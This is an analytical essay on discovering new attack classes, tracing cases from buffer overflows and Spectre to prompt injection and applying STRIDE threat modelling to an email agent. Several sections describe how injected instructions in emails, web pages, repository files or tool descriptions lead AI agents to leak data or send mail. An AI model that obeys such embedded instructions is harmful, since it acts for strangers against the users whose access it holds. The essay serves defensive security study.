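# How to find the unknown attack surfaces of a new technology

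## Attack surfaces, vulnerability classes and what counts as finding a new one

An attack surface is the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data, according to *attack surface*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *attack surface definitions*, a paper on the term's competing meanings, quotes one definition that covers the code, interfaces and protocols available to all users, and another that is just a list of features such as open network sockets. The broad definition is more useful for a new technology because a list of features can include only the entry points somebody has already thought of.

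For example, an AI agent might read an employee's email and send messages on her behalf. It runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, and the software around the model turns some of those replies into actions. The agent's attack surface includes the employee's typed requests, every email a stranger sends her, any attachments, and any web page the agent opens by following a link. It also includes outgoing mail, because a stolen document would be sent out that way.

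If the agent follows an instruction in an incoming email to forward a contract to an outsider, it has a vulnerability, which is a specific flaw in one system that an attacker can use. A vulnerability class is a group of flaws with the same underlying cause. Here, the cause is that the model follows instructions in text it should only read. A technique is one way of carrying out an attack within the class. An attacker might disguise the instruction as a notice from the IT department, put it in an attachment or write it in another language, but the cause would be the same. *Vulnerability Classes*, a tutorial page from CVE North Stars, quotes a textbook that describes a class as "a mental device to conceptualize software flaws". People define these classes, and they do so in different ways.

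### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The class in the example is prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system. The developer's instructions and the user's words reach the model together, and the model often can't tell which of them carry authority, according to MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry gives the example of a small chatbot that explains the difference between two numbered items. If a user types an extra command after the second number, the chatbot obeys it. The developer of that chatbot can refuse anything that isn't a number, but an email agent has to accept whatever people write. Real cases are similar. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public database of reported flaws, includes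 one from November 2026 in which logged-in users of OpsTree REMS could make its chat assistant disclose its hidden instructions.

Prompt injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads. The attacker needs no account and no direct contact with the agent. An attacker can email an employee, and when she asks the agent to summarize her inbox, instructions in that email can make the agent use her access to documents and send mail from her account. Agents that read files have the same exposure. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a flaw in Theia, a programming environment, that let an attacker place prompt files in a code repository. When a programmer opened the repository, those files replaced the system instructions of the programmer's AI assistant. Combined with other features, this could let the attacker steal data or run commands on the machine.

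### A second flaw or a new class

Suppose a tester then finds that the email agent also follows instructions in calendar invitations. The maker must fix another flaw, perhaps a worse one, but anyone who knew about the email flaw could have put calendar invitations on a checklist. The first person to notice that a language model would follow instructions in the text it was reading had no such item to check, and the discovery gave people reason to suspect every system that fed outside text to such a model.

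A vulnerability can surprise a technology's maker and still belong to a known class. For example, the maker might not expect that an outsider could work out from the timing of the agent's replies whether a certain name appears in the mailbox. But timing leaks are an old class, and MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, gives them their own entry in its catalogue.

Public records distinguish individual vulnerabilities from classes of vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a CVE identifier refers to a particular publicly disclosed vulnerability. A number in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) refers to the kind of mistake behind a vulnerability, which MITRE calls a weakness. CIRCL lists 14,059 vulnerabilities under path traversal, the class in which a file name supplied by an outsider leads a program outside the folder where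 it should stay, and 29 under prompt injection. The fourteen-thousandth path traversal flaw still needed fixing, but it is unlikely to have changed anyone's idea of what could go wrong. The count of 29 doesn't show how common prompt injection is, because MITRE added the entry only in November 2024 and the database includes only vulnerabilities that people have reported and labelled.

### Ways of searching, and the oracle problem

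In threat modelling, a team sketches the system's design, such as an agent's inbox, model and outbox, and lists the attacks possible at each step, before or instead of testing it. Fuzzing uses a program to generate very many inputs, feed them to the system and check for signs of failure. People, and now AI models too, also read the source code for mistakes. A company can run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report, or offer prizes in a public competition where many people attack one target. In automated red-teaming, the defenders build or train an attacker, often another language model, and have it attack the system repeatedly.

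Each of these methods needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a test has exposed a failure. Software testers have long known that good oracles are scarce. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain the difficulty with a function that identifies leap years. The oracle is easy in that case because anyone can look up whether 1900 was a leap year, but for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance, and finding them by hand takes a lot of effort. Crashes are easier to recognize as failures because almost no program is supposed to crash.

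An email agent that forwards a contract to a stranger does not crash, because forwarding documents is its normal work. Whether this was a theft depends on what the employee wanted. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* says that a product's security policy, meaning the set of behaviours that are valid for it, is usually implicit in the code or in the programmer's assumptions, and that breaches of business rules may produce no clear error. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) also points out that one engineer's oracle, or way of judging whether behaviour is correct, may differ from another's.

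So testers make do with partial oracles. For example, they can plant a fake password in the mailbox and raise an alarm if it leaves. This catches theft of the password but misses an email that makes the agent delete an invoice, or slant a summary so that the employee trusts the wrong supplier. In those cases the test triggers the flaw but the log records a pass, an error that *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) calls a false negative. More testing of the same sort won't help, because the tests already trigger the flaw without detecting it.

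Comparing two runs can catch a wider range of flaws. A tester gives the agent the same inbox twice, once with an extra advertisement in it, and treats any change in whom the agent writes to as suspect. Mughal and Bilal call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. It requires no description of the attack, which makes it attractive for finding unforeseen ones. However, the tester still has to decide what should stay the same, and will miss flaws that affect only other parts of the agent's behavior.

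A language model can also act as the judge. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that language models had written or served as, and in just over half of them the verdict was not based on a specification of correct behaviour. Researchers mostly graded these oracles by how closely they resembled an existing oracle, and less often by whether they caught planted faults. The review covers the testing of ordinary software and leaves out attacks on AI systems, so it gives no error rate for a model that judges an email agent. However, agreement with existing oracles shows little about how a model would judge a failure that none of those oracles had been used on, which is a reason for caution when a model judges possible new classes.

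### Measures of discovery

Findings per hour, the obvious score for a search, is easy to inflate. A fuzzer that reaches one faulty line of code by forty routes may report forty failures. The hours may be machine time or an expert's time, and they may leave out weeks of preparation. The rate also tends to fall as the easy flaws run out, so a good team that starts late can look worse than a mediocre one that started early.

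With AI systems, researchers more often count successes per attempt. The same input can fail nine times and work on the tenth, which is why MITRE advises testers to run each prompt-injection test several times. But "attack success rate" can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios that attackers broke at least once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *k* attempts break a scenario with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is about 63%, so an evaluator could correctly report either 1% or 63% for the same agent. Neither figure measures how many different techniques succeeded.

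Lead time over attackers is the interval between the defenders' discovery of a flaw and the attackers' discovery or first use of it. This is close to what defenders care about, but it is very hard to observe because attackers do not publish when they found or first used a flaw. Attackers may have used a zero-day, a vulnerability they can use before the maker knows of it or has a fix, for years before anyone noticed. In that case, an apparent lead of six months was actually a lag. If no attack ever comes to light, the defenders may have found the flaw first, or no attackers may have been looking for it.

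The number of distinct classes is the closest measure of novelty. Claims to have found new classes are old and hard to check. In *Insert a classy pun*, a post on the blog of the vulnerability database OSVDB, Jericho complained that the security industry had no commonly accepted list of classes. Jericho also recalled Microsoft's statement that it had found and fixed two classes nobody else had discovered, and was still asking what they were. Without a public description, outsiders could not confirm that the classes were new or that Microsoft had found them first.

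### Why class counts depend on the catalogue

CWE is now the largest such list, and it shows how much a count of vulnerability classes depends on how they are divided. MITRE's *2025 key insights* gives four levels of abstraction for CWE entries, from broadest to narrowest: pillar, class, base and variant. ("Class" is the name of one level here, but a vulnerability class in the general sense can sit at any of them.) MITRE's *CWE-22*, the path traversal entry, is at the base level. A broader entry above it covers names that lead to the wrong resource, and two narrower entries below it cover relative and absolute paths. MITRE also lists fifteen path traversal entries that differ only in the exact string or form of path. A tester who got out of the email agent's attachment folder in all fifteen ways could report one class, two or fifteen, and cite CWE for each count.

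MITRE recommends labelling vulnerabilities with base or variant entries, which narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) compares the labels of the security company VulnCheck with NIST's own and reports 59.5% agreement. VulnCheck labelled one flaw as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in a visitor's browser, while NIST labelled it as SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. The Theia flaw has two labels, prompt injection and the inclusion of material from an untrusted source. MITRE cautions in its notes on prompt injection that the indirect form may belong under a different weakness, because the root cause may be the developer's trust in a third party's text.

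The CWE catalogue also changes for reasons unrelated to discovery. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that version 5.0 came out in October 2026 with 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new. One new entry covers chips whose finished circuit behaves differently from the simulated design, and MITRE says it fills a gap in coverage. The prompt injection entry cites work published in 2023, a year before the entry was created. Anyone who counted new CWE entries as new classes would get the dates wrong and often be wrong about what was new. The length of the list also doesn't show how many weaknesses people encounter in practice. MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* reports that the data behind its 2025 ranking contained 571 of the more than 900 weaknesses in the catalogue.

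As of April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* included only 17 of the 944 weaknesses in its catalogue, and only four of the 17 were specific to AI. MITRE says it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit. A research team that announces ten new classes of attack on language models may therefore have found ten techniques that exploit the same weakness.

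MITRE's definition of a base weakness requires enough detail for a reader to infer specific methods of detection and prevention. This suggests a workable test for a supposedly new class, which is to ask whether the known defences against an existing class would have caught it if properly applied. By that test, the fifteen path strings belong to one class. There is at least a case for treating indirect prompt injection as separate from direct prompt injection, since checking what the employee types does nothing about what strangers send her.

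### Kinds of evidence

Researchers learn about these search methods from four sorts of evidence. Case histories reconstruct how a particular class was discovered. They are nearly the only direct evidence about new classes and can prove that a route to discovery exists, but they rarely record the searches that took the same route and found nothing. Controlled experiments give several people or tools the same system and compare the results. The experimenter usually needs a list of the system's flaws beforehand to score the results, so experiments are better at measuring the discovery of known kinds of flaw.

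Field records, such as bounty payments and vulnerability databases, cover far more systems than any experiment could, and under real conditions. But they also depend on who was looking, what they chose to report and how someone labelled it. Statistical methods use the pattern of past findings, such as how many turned up only once, to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of problem. The estimate applies only to further testing of the same sort with the same oracle, so it doesn't cover an attacker who tries something else.

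## How new kinds of attack were first found

When a new kind of attack was discovered depends on what counts as discovery. One person notices a flaw, another works out that attackers can use it, and years may pass before anyone looks for the same mistake in other systems.

### Four classes from ordinary software and hardware

In a buffer overflow, a program writes data past the region of memory meant for it and overwrites something else, sometimes the information that decides what the computer runs next. *Buffer Overflows and History* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008) traces this kind of attack to a 1972 study by James P. Anderson. One operating system of the time had a function that copied data between a user's memory and its own without checking the addresses properly, so a user could overwrite part of the system and take control of the machine. Time-sharing computers, which many people used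 at once, were then about ten years old.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Project* describes how it used flaws in Unix utility programs to reach thousands of machines. One flaw was a buffer overflow in fingerd, a program that gave out information about a computer's users. Veytsman (2016), in *A tale of two worms, three vulnerabilities, and one National Security Agency*, reproduces a message from that week by the engineer Paul Vixie. Vixie had long known about the hole in the mail program that the worm also used, but he called the fingerd bug "a big surprise", even though buffer overflows had been described in print 16 years earlier.

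Jeff Forristal, writing as rain.forest.puppy, described SQL injection in a hacker magazine on Christmas Day 1998. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) pointed out that Microsoft's database accepted several commands in one message, and that web pages pasted visitors' text straight into those messages, so a visitor could add a command. According to eSecurity Planet, Forristal noticed something unusual while writing about ways into a Windows server. A colleague told Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem.

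Format string attacks had a similar start. Programs written in C often print text from a template, called a format string, that mixes ordinary words with codes for inserting values. If a user can supply the template, the program carries out the user's codes. *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities* (scut, 2001) dates public knowledge of the bug to June 1999 and the realization that it was dangerous to June 2000. In between, programmers treated it as an ordinary mistake. Then an exploit for a flaw more than six years old in WU-FTPD, a popular file server, reached a public mailing list. *Hack Proofing Your Network* describes the shock of seeing supposedly benign bugs give strangers full control.

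Rowhammer is a physical fault in main memory (DRAM), which holds each bit as a small electric charge. Reading one row of cells very often can flip bits in the row next to it. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, recalls that the group behind the first scientific study was already investigating what goes wrong as memory cells shrink. The researchers knew that reading disturbs neighbouring cells in flash memory and wanted to know how common this was in DRAM. Using a programmable test rig they had built, they found errors in 110 of 129 memory modules, the earliest from 2010 (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016, *RowHammer*). Reviewers at one conference rejected the first study in 2013, and another conference published it in 2014.

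Manufacturers had known about the fault since at least 2012, according to *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017), and hammering memory was already a quality test. The academics showed that the fault was also a security problem, because a program with no special rights could use it to flip bits in memory it was not allowed to touch. They suggested that an attacker could take over a computer this way, and Google researchers did so in 2015.

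### Spectre and Meltdown

When a program reaches a decision that depends on data that hasn't arrived from memory, a modern processor guesses the outcome and carries on. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results. Designers assumed that this was safe because the program never receives the discarded results. But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data, and an attacker can tell what is in the cache by timing later reads. In *Spectre Attacks* (2018), Kocher, Genkin and colleagues showed how to steer the guesses so that a victim program leaks its secrets. They also used JavaScript, the language of code in web pages, to read a browser's memory. Meltdown, a related attack, lets an ordinary program on an Intel processor read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system.

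Processors had guessed in this way since the mid-1990s. *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (Fogh, 2018) describes several lines of research that led towards the flaw. Work on cache timing began around 2005. In 2013 a team noticed that a processor does much of the work of a forbidden read before blocking it, and that this behavior reveals the layout of the kernel's memory but not its contents. In 2016 others found that the part of the processor that predicts which branch a program will take also leaked information. Fogh, a malware researcher who did this work mostly in the evenings, also wrote a program to search for leaks automatically.

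For a long time, the people closest to the flaw did not believe it existed. Taipei Times (2018) reports that Fogh discussed the idea in August 2016 with Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology, who replied that chipmakers would have caught such a hole in testing. Around the turn of the year, Fogh connected the idea to speculative execution, the technical name for the processor's guessing. In March 2017 he proposed a joint project to the Graz group, but they all decided to finish other work first.

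Jann Horn, a 22-year-old researcher at Google, found both flaws in April 2017 and reported them to the chipmakers on 1 June. On 28 July Fogh, unaware of this, published a post about a failed attempt to read kernel memory. In November Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer, discussed Fogh's post with friends in Dresden and had working code by two in the morning. The Graz group had by then noticed that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were putting a puzzling amount of effort into one of the group's own security patches. The group ran the test on 3 December and told Intel the next day. Gruber (2018) quotes a Wired account in which Intel told the group it was the fourth to report the new class of attack within months.

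Paul Kocher, who had found Spectre separately from Horn, called this a crazy coincidence. Fogh's explanation is that researchers all start from the same map of published work, so they see the same blank areas. The dates support his explanation, but they also suggest that the four reports were less independent than they sound. Fortune (2018) lists Prescher and his colleague Werner Haas among the independent discoverers, but Prescher started from Fogh's post. The Graz researchers had heard the idea from Fogh and had seen large companies act as if something were wrong. Horn and Kocher are better evidence that the flaw was ready to be found, since neither seems to have had a hint that it existed. But Fogh drew his map after the flaw was public. Researchers must have searched other blank areas and found nothing, and nobody has written up those searches as near misses.

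Kocher and colleagues call Spectre a new class of attack, although cache timing attacks were already known. Spectre gets around existing protections against cache timing, which supports their claim. Meltdown is harder to classify because the Graz patch, KAISER, was a defence against the older leak of the kernel's layout and turned out to block Meltdown as well, though not Spectre.

### Log4Shell

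Many Java programs use a free library called Log4j to record events. According to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, Log4j's maintainers accepted a feature from a member of the public in 2013. The feature let the library look up data and objects by name through JNDI, a standard Java service. The board found that the maintainers had followed their normal process.

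A JNDI lookup can lead to another computer, so if an attacker chooses the name to look up, the program may fetch an object from the attacker's machine and run the attacker's code. Logs often contain text from strangers, such as what people type into a login page, so the new feature let strangers choose the names it looked up.

Muñoz and Mirosh made the underlying weakness public at the Black Hat conference in August 2016, in *A Journey from JNDI/LDAP Manipulation to Remote Code Execution Dream Land*. They worked at HPE Fortify, which makes tools for checking code, and called the weakness JNDI injection. According to Black Hat's abstract of the same title (2016), this kind of attack came from malware that targeted Java applets, small programs inside web pages. So an attacker used it first, and the researchers showed that web applications had the same problem.

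Log4j had contained the feature for three years by then. Burton, Kim and colleagues, of the security company Infoblox, write that other people published detailed explanations after the talk, but none identified Log4j as vulnerable. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business finally reported the flaw on 24 November 2021. A proposed fix was public on 29 November, and HHS, the US health department, dates the first known exploitation to 1 December. The attackers may have read the fix or found the flaw themselves. Somebody then disclosed the flaw before an upgrade was generally available.

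One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability, and the Cyber Safety Review Board expects vulnerable copies of the software to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer. The board was surprised to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though it had no authoritative data.

Log4Shell therefore belonged to a class of vulnerability that had been public for five years, yet it took up more of defenders' time than most new classes do. In principle, anyone with the 2016 slides could have searched Java libraries for lookups that accept names from outside the program. But there were thousands of libraries to check, and few people would have guessed that a logging library looked anything up.

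### Attacks on learning systems

The first attacks on AI are also hard to date. Researchers usually trace adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them, to a paper that Christian Szegedy and colleagues released in December 2013. They were studying what image classifiers had learned, and used an optimisation program to find the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. The changes were invisible to people. But spammers had already been rewording messages to get past machine-learning filters for about ten years, so the 2013 date applies only to modern neural networks.

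In training-data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. Theorists had studied learning from maliciously altered examples since the 1980s, and in 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues included such attacks in a general classification of attacks on machine learning. Researchers later demonstrated them. In 2016 Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference, which works out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Genetics researchers had shown in 2008 that a similar attack could use published averages to reveal whether someone's DNA was in a study.

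### Prompt injection

OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Many of them built products by writing an instruction, such as to translate, and adding the customer's text underneath. In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples on Twitter in which the customer's text contained an instruction to disregard the developer's, and the model followed it. The attack required no special tools or access to the model's internals. Within a day or so, the programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. Preamble, a security company, then said that it had privately reported the same behaviour to OpenAI in May. By the end of September, Twitter users were making a company's automated account post nonsense.

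Finding this attack took no technical skill, so 27 months looks like a long time. One reason may be that early GPT-3 did not follow instructions very well. OpenAI did not make versions trained to follow instructions the default until January 2022, and the public discovery came about eight months later. Many users may also have seen this behavior and thought of it as a quirk, as programmers had with format strings.

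The indirect form followed quickly. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, then a few weeks old, would follow instructions placed in a web page. In April 2025 the company Invariant Labs reported that a malicious supplier could hide instructions in the description of an outside tool, the short text an agent reads to learn what the tool does. The Model Context Protocol, the standard that made such tools easy to connect, was then five months old. Poisoned tool descriptions have the same cause as poisoned emails and web pages, so they are better described as a new entry point than as a new class of attack.

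Tenable's *HackedGPT*, from November 2025, presents seven vulnerabilities and techniques in ChatGPT. One requires the user only to ask a question, because ChatGPT searches the web and finds a page containing the attacker's instructions. Another exploits the way ChatGPT browsed. A separate model read web pages and had no access to the user's stored memories, so an attack on it should have been harmless. But the main model read its answers as part of the conversation, and those answers could contain the attacker's instructions. Tenable's researchers found this by working out how the parts of the product fitted together. The causes of all seven had been described before, but together they could leak private data from a product with hundreds of millions of users.

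### The record in one table

The last column includes exploits by researchers where those are the earliest on record.

| Class | First public description | How the finders got there | Age of the technology | First known exploit or attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Anderson's study, 1972 | Analysis of working systems by hand | Time-sharing: about 10 years | Morris worm, 1988 |
| SQL injection | Jeff Forristal, 1998 | Probing a common web server by hand | Database-backed websites: a few years | Undated; broad criminal use by about 2008 |
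| Format strings | Bug public 1999, danger shown 2000 | Exploiting a bug thought harmless | C's print functions: over 25 years | WU-FTPD exploit, June 2000 |
| Rowhammer | US university and Intel researchers, 2014 | Analogy with flash memory, and a test rig | DRAM: over 40 years | Google researchers, 2015 |
| Spectre and Meltdown | Jann Horn and three other teams, 2018 | Extension of earlier timing attacks | Speculative processors: over 20 years | The finders' own tests, 2017 |
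| JNDI injection | Two HPE researchers, 2016 | Malware samples | JNDI: over 15 years | Malware against applets, 2015; Log4Shell, 2021 |
| Adversarial examples | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | An optimiser, during basic research | Deep image classifiers: 1 to 2 years | Evasion of spam filters by 2004, if that counts |
| Training-data poisoning | Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Reasoning on paper | Learning spam filters: a few years | Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016, arguably |
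| Membership inference | Shokri and colleagues, 2016 | Extension of an attack on genetic data | Machine learning as an online service: a few years | The finders' own tests, 2016 |
| Prompt injection | Riley Goodside, 2022 | Typing prompts by hand | GPT-3: 27 months | Twitter bot, the same month |
| Indirect prompt injection | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Extension of the direct form | Chatbots that read the web: months at most | The finders' own tests, 2023 |
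| Poisoned tool descriptions | Invariant Labs, 2025 | Extension of the indirect form | Model Context Protocol: 5 months | The finders' own tests, 2025 |

The waiting time in the fourth column falls from decades to months, partly because far more people now attack new products as soon as they come out. The choice of starting point also explains some of the fall. The wait for prompt injection would be longer if counted from the first language models, and the wait for Rowhammer would be much shorter if counted from 2010, when the earliest affected modules were made.

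### Analogy, broken assumptions, tools and attacks

Five of the twelve entries came from extending or borrowing an older attack or fault: Rowhammer, Spectre, membership inference, indirect prompt injection and poisoned tool descriptions. People found four others by trying things by hand. Tools were essential to two discoveries: a test rig for Rowhammer and an optimiser for adversarial examples. Fuzzers have since found processor flaws as well. Poisoning was found by reasoning on paper, and JNDI injection was found from an attack.

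These counts are rough. If tool descriptions and indirect prompt injection don't count as separate classes, analogy accounts for only three cases out of ten. Counting more extensions as new classes makes analogy look like a better method. The count of one class found through an attack is probably too low, because the list consists mostly of classes that researchers published. If discovery means the moment when most defenders took notice, the buffer overflow was also discovered through an attack, the Morris worm.

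Nine of the twelve kinds of attack can be described as breaking an assumption that one layer of a system makes about another. The web page's author assumed that the database would treat a visitor's words as data. To keep programs out of each other's memory, operating systems rely on the assumption that reading one row of a memory chip doesn't change the next row. The three exceptions, adversarial examples, poisoning and membership inference, come from the way models learn. The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because many flaws in familiar classes, including every path traversal flaw, also involve one layer trusting another, and almost any flaw can be described in hindsight as a failed assumption. The evidence would be stronger if someone had listed a system's assumptions beforehand and a new kind of attack had then broken one of them.

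scut came fairly close in 2001. The paper describes format strings as one case of a "channeling problem", in which data and commands travel together and special characters tell them apart. Its other examples include old telephone networks, where callers could seize a line by playing the control tones into it. SQL injection fits the description, and prompt injection fits it even better because a language model has no reliable special characters at all. A developer who had asked in 2020 which part of GPT-3's input was data and which was command would have been very near the answer. There is no record of how many people asked that question about other products and learned nothing.

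The list is also a hand-picked set of famous attack classes, which are famous partly because they affected many systems or made a good story. A class that applied to only one kind of factory controller would be unlikely to appear on it. The proportions are therefore a poor guide for dividing a testing budget.

### Classes that stay inside a company

In May 2005 Window Snyder, a security strategist at Microsoft, told a conference that the company had found and fixed two classes of vulnerability she had not seen anywhere else. The Register's *Microsoft unveils details of software security process* (2005) reports that after finding the first examples, the developers searched all of Windows XP and removed the rest. Snyder identified the classes only by made-up code names, "Ginger" and "Photon".

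Snyder had not seen the classes elsewhere, which is only modest evidence that they were new. Jericho, whose post asked Microsoft for the details, mentions a third case. In September 2006, the researcher Stefan Esser announced a new class in PHP web applications and also gave no details at first.

A company that has fixed a class of flaw in its own product has little reason to describe it, because the description would help attackers target customers who have not updated and other companies that made the same mistake. Flaws that nobody outside the company has reported may never get CVE identifiers. Rowhammer could also have stayed private. Manufacturers already knew of the fault, and the public learned how widespread it was because a university group had the equipment to measure it. Attackers have even more reason to keep quiet. scut thought it safe to assume that exploits already existed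 for most of the format string flaws that were still unpublished in 2001.

The public record therefore undercounts discoveries by makers and by attackers, and nobody knows by how much. It probably overstates the share made by outside researchers, who build careers on publishing.

Snyder also described in the talk how, late in the work on the same Windows update, an outside firm analysing the code found a batch of integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. This class of bug was well known, but Microsoft had not been looking for it the way it looked for others. When its staff did look, they found integer overflows in many places, and the company delayed the release by six weeks to fix them.

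### Between knowing a class and defending against it

A kind of attack can stay dangerous for decades after it is published. Buffer overflows were described in 1972, but Shostack + Friends Blog argues that compilers and operating systems got proper defences against them only after a hacker called Aleph One explained the attack openly in 1996. The blog attributes the delay to secrecy. Another explanation is that strangers could reach few computers in 1972, so there was less to defend against. That explains only part of the delay, because the Morris worm had shown the danger by 1988.

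The 1998 article that announced SQL injection also told programmers how to stop it, by quoting visitors' text properly, checking that numbers were numbers and using stored procedures, which are commands written in advance. eWeek (2009) quoted Tom Cross of IBM as saying that criminals had learned to exploit the flaw broadly only in the previous year or year and a half. A great many websites were still vulnerable, and secrecy doesn't explain why, because defenders had had the warning and the instructions for about ten years. Microsoft's first response can't have helped, but the larger difficulty was that each site's programmers had to make the repair themselves.

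Even when one party can fix a problem for everyone, the fix may not work. After the Rowhammer paper, most computer makers set their machines to refresh memory more often, which slows them down and uses more energy. Memory makers then added protection inside the chips and claimed that the new generation was free of the fault. In 2020 Mutlu's group and colleagues defeated that protection, and later work defeated it in every protected chip tested. Memory cells had also kept shrinking, and it now takes far fewer reads to flip a bit. Two of the major manufacturers published papers on their defences in 2023, at least eleven years after the industry became aware of the problem.

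Defenders had more success with format string flaws. scut explained in 2001 that a program could find these flaws in source code automatically, which was not true of buffer overflows. Once people took the danger seriously, they had an easy way to look for it. JNDI injection was harder to look for in practice, because the owners of vulnerable systems often did not know that their systems contained Log4j.

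Prompt injection still has no complete fix and no reliable automatic check. Language models have no way to receive commands separately from data, as SQL databases can, and training them to rank some instructions above others helps but doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) called the problem hard and open more than three years after Goodside's posts, and Tenable expected no systematic fix in the near future. OpenAI also said that it had not yet seen significant adoption of the technique by attackers. That is not much comfort, because criminals mostly left SQL injection alone for a decade and then used it everywhere.

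## Threat modelling tested in controlled experiments

Researchers worked out training-data poisoning in theory before anyone demonstrated it, which is unusual among the famous kinds of attack. Threat modelling is an attempt to make such reasoning routine, often with a fixed set of questions about the system's design. Researchers have tested one popular set, Microsoft's STRIDE, in several experiments.

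### STRIDE on the email agent

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen break STRIDE into four steps in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram. The email agent's diagram shows the external entities (the employee, the strangers who write to her and outside websites), the agent itself as a process, and the mailbox and document folder as data stores. Arrows between them represent data flows such as emails and requests. The analyst also marks trust boundaries, which separate parts of the system with different levels of privilege. Every email from outside crosses the boundary between the strangers and the agent.

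In the second step, the analyst assigns each element of the diagram one or more of six threat categories, whose initials spell STRIDE. A process gets all six. An external entity gets only spoofing and repudiation, while data flows and data stores get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. In the third step, the analyst looks through Microsoft's twelve ready-made threat trees for threats that apply, and in the fourth, writes those threats up.

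| Category | Question about the email agent | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone pose as the employee or a colleague? | Forged sender addresses, stolen logins |
| Tampering | Can someone change data in transit or in storage? | Altered files in a shared folder |
| Repudiation | Can someone deny having done something? | No record of whether the employee or the agent sent a message |
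| Information disclosure | Can someone read what they should not? | Intercepted mail, a document sent to the wrong person |
| Denial of service | Can someone make the agent unavailable? | A flood of very long emails |
| Elevation of privilege | Can someone do what only the employee may do? | A stranger who gets the agent to act for them |

Elevation of privilege leads the analyst most directly to indirect prompt injection, because the attack lets a stranger who is only allowed to email the employee give orders to her agent. Information disclosure can also lead there if the analyst starts from a leaked contract and asks what could have made the agent send it. Spoofing and tampering mostly lead away from it, because the malicious email can come from its real sender and arrive unaltered. Repudiation and denial of service don't help.

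Even when the analyst asks the right question, the answer depends on a fact that isn't in the diagram. In 2021, a careful analyst might have said that strangers could not do what only the employee was allowed to do, because they had no login. To answer better, the analyst would have had to know or suspect that a language model may obey text it should only read. It also matters where the analyst asks about elevation of privilege. An incoming email is a data flow, so the question isn't asked there. It is asked about the agent, where the analyst may be thinking about bugs in the code.

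*LLM in the Middle* (2025) adapts each STRIDE category to language models and links the threats to a published list of known risks. It also rescores threats for each setting. For example, wasting a model's tokens (the units of text it processes) scores as more severe where the attacker needs no special privileges. These changes make STRIDE easier to use on the next system, but they came after people had discovered the attacks.

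### Attack trees and catalogues

To build an attack tree, the analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top and splits it into alternative ways of reaching it and steps that the attacker must combine. To get the contract, an attacker could steal the employee's password or misuse the agent. Misusing the agent requires getting text in front of the model, having the model follow it, and sending a message out without anyone's approval. The tree shows that blocking any one of these steps stops that line of attack, but only if the analyst has thought of misusing the agent in the first place.

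There is little evidence that attack trees work better than other methods. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre in which 63 students found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, which are structured accounts of how someone might abuse a system. Nobody checked whether the threats were correct. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) mentions a similar experiment with practitioners, where the difference was not statistically significant.

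Catalogues can supply facts that the analyst lacks. MITRE ATLAS lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, and OWASP, a security organisation, publishes a list of the main risks in applications built on language models. Both include prompt injection, so an analyst who uses either one will check whether the email agent follows instructions in the emails it reads. Teams can use catalogues to learn from each other's discoveries, but catalogues only cover attacks that someone has already found.

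### Students

When Scandariato and colleagues ran their study, Microsoft had never published figures on how well STRIDE worked. They studied 57 final-year master's students in computer science over three years of a course. In the first two years, ten teams of about four analysed an online newspaper publishing system, using about 50 pages of documentation. The teams began in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish.

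The average team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of existing threats that a team found, averaged only 0.36. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty and didn't seem to realize how much they had missed. Teams that thought the search for threats was harder tended to find more.

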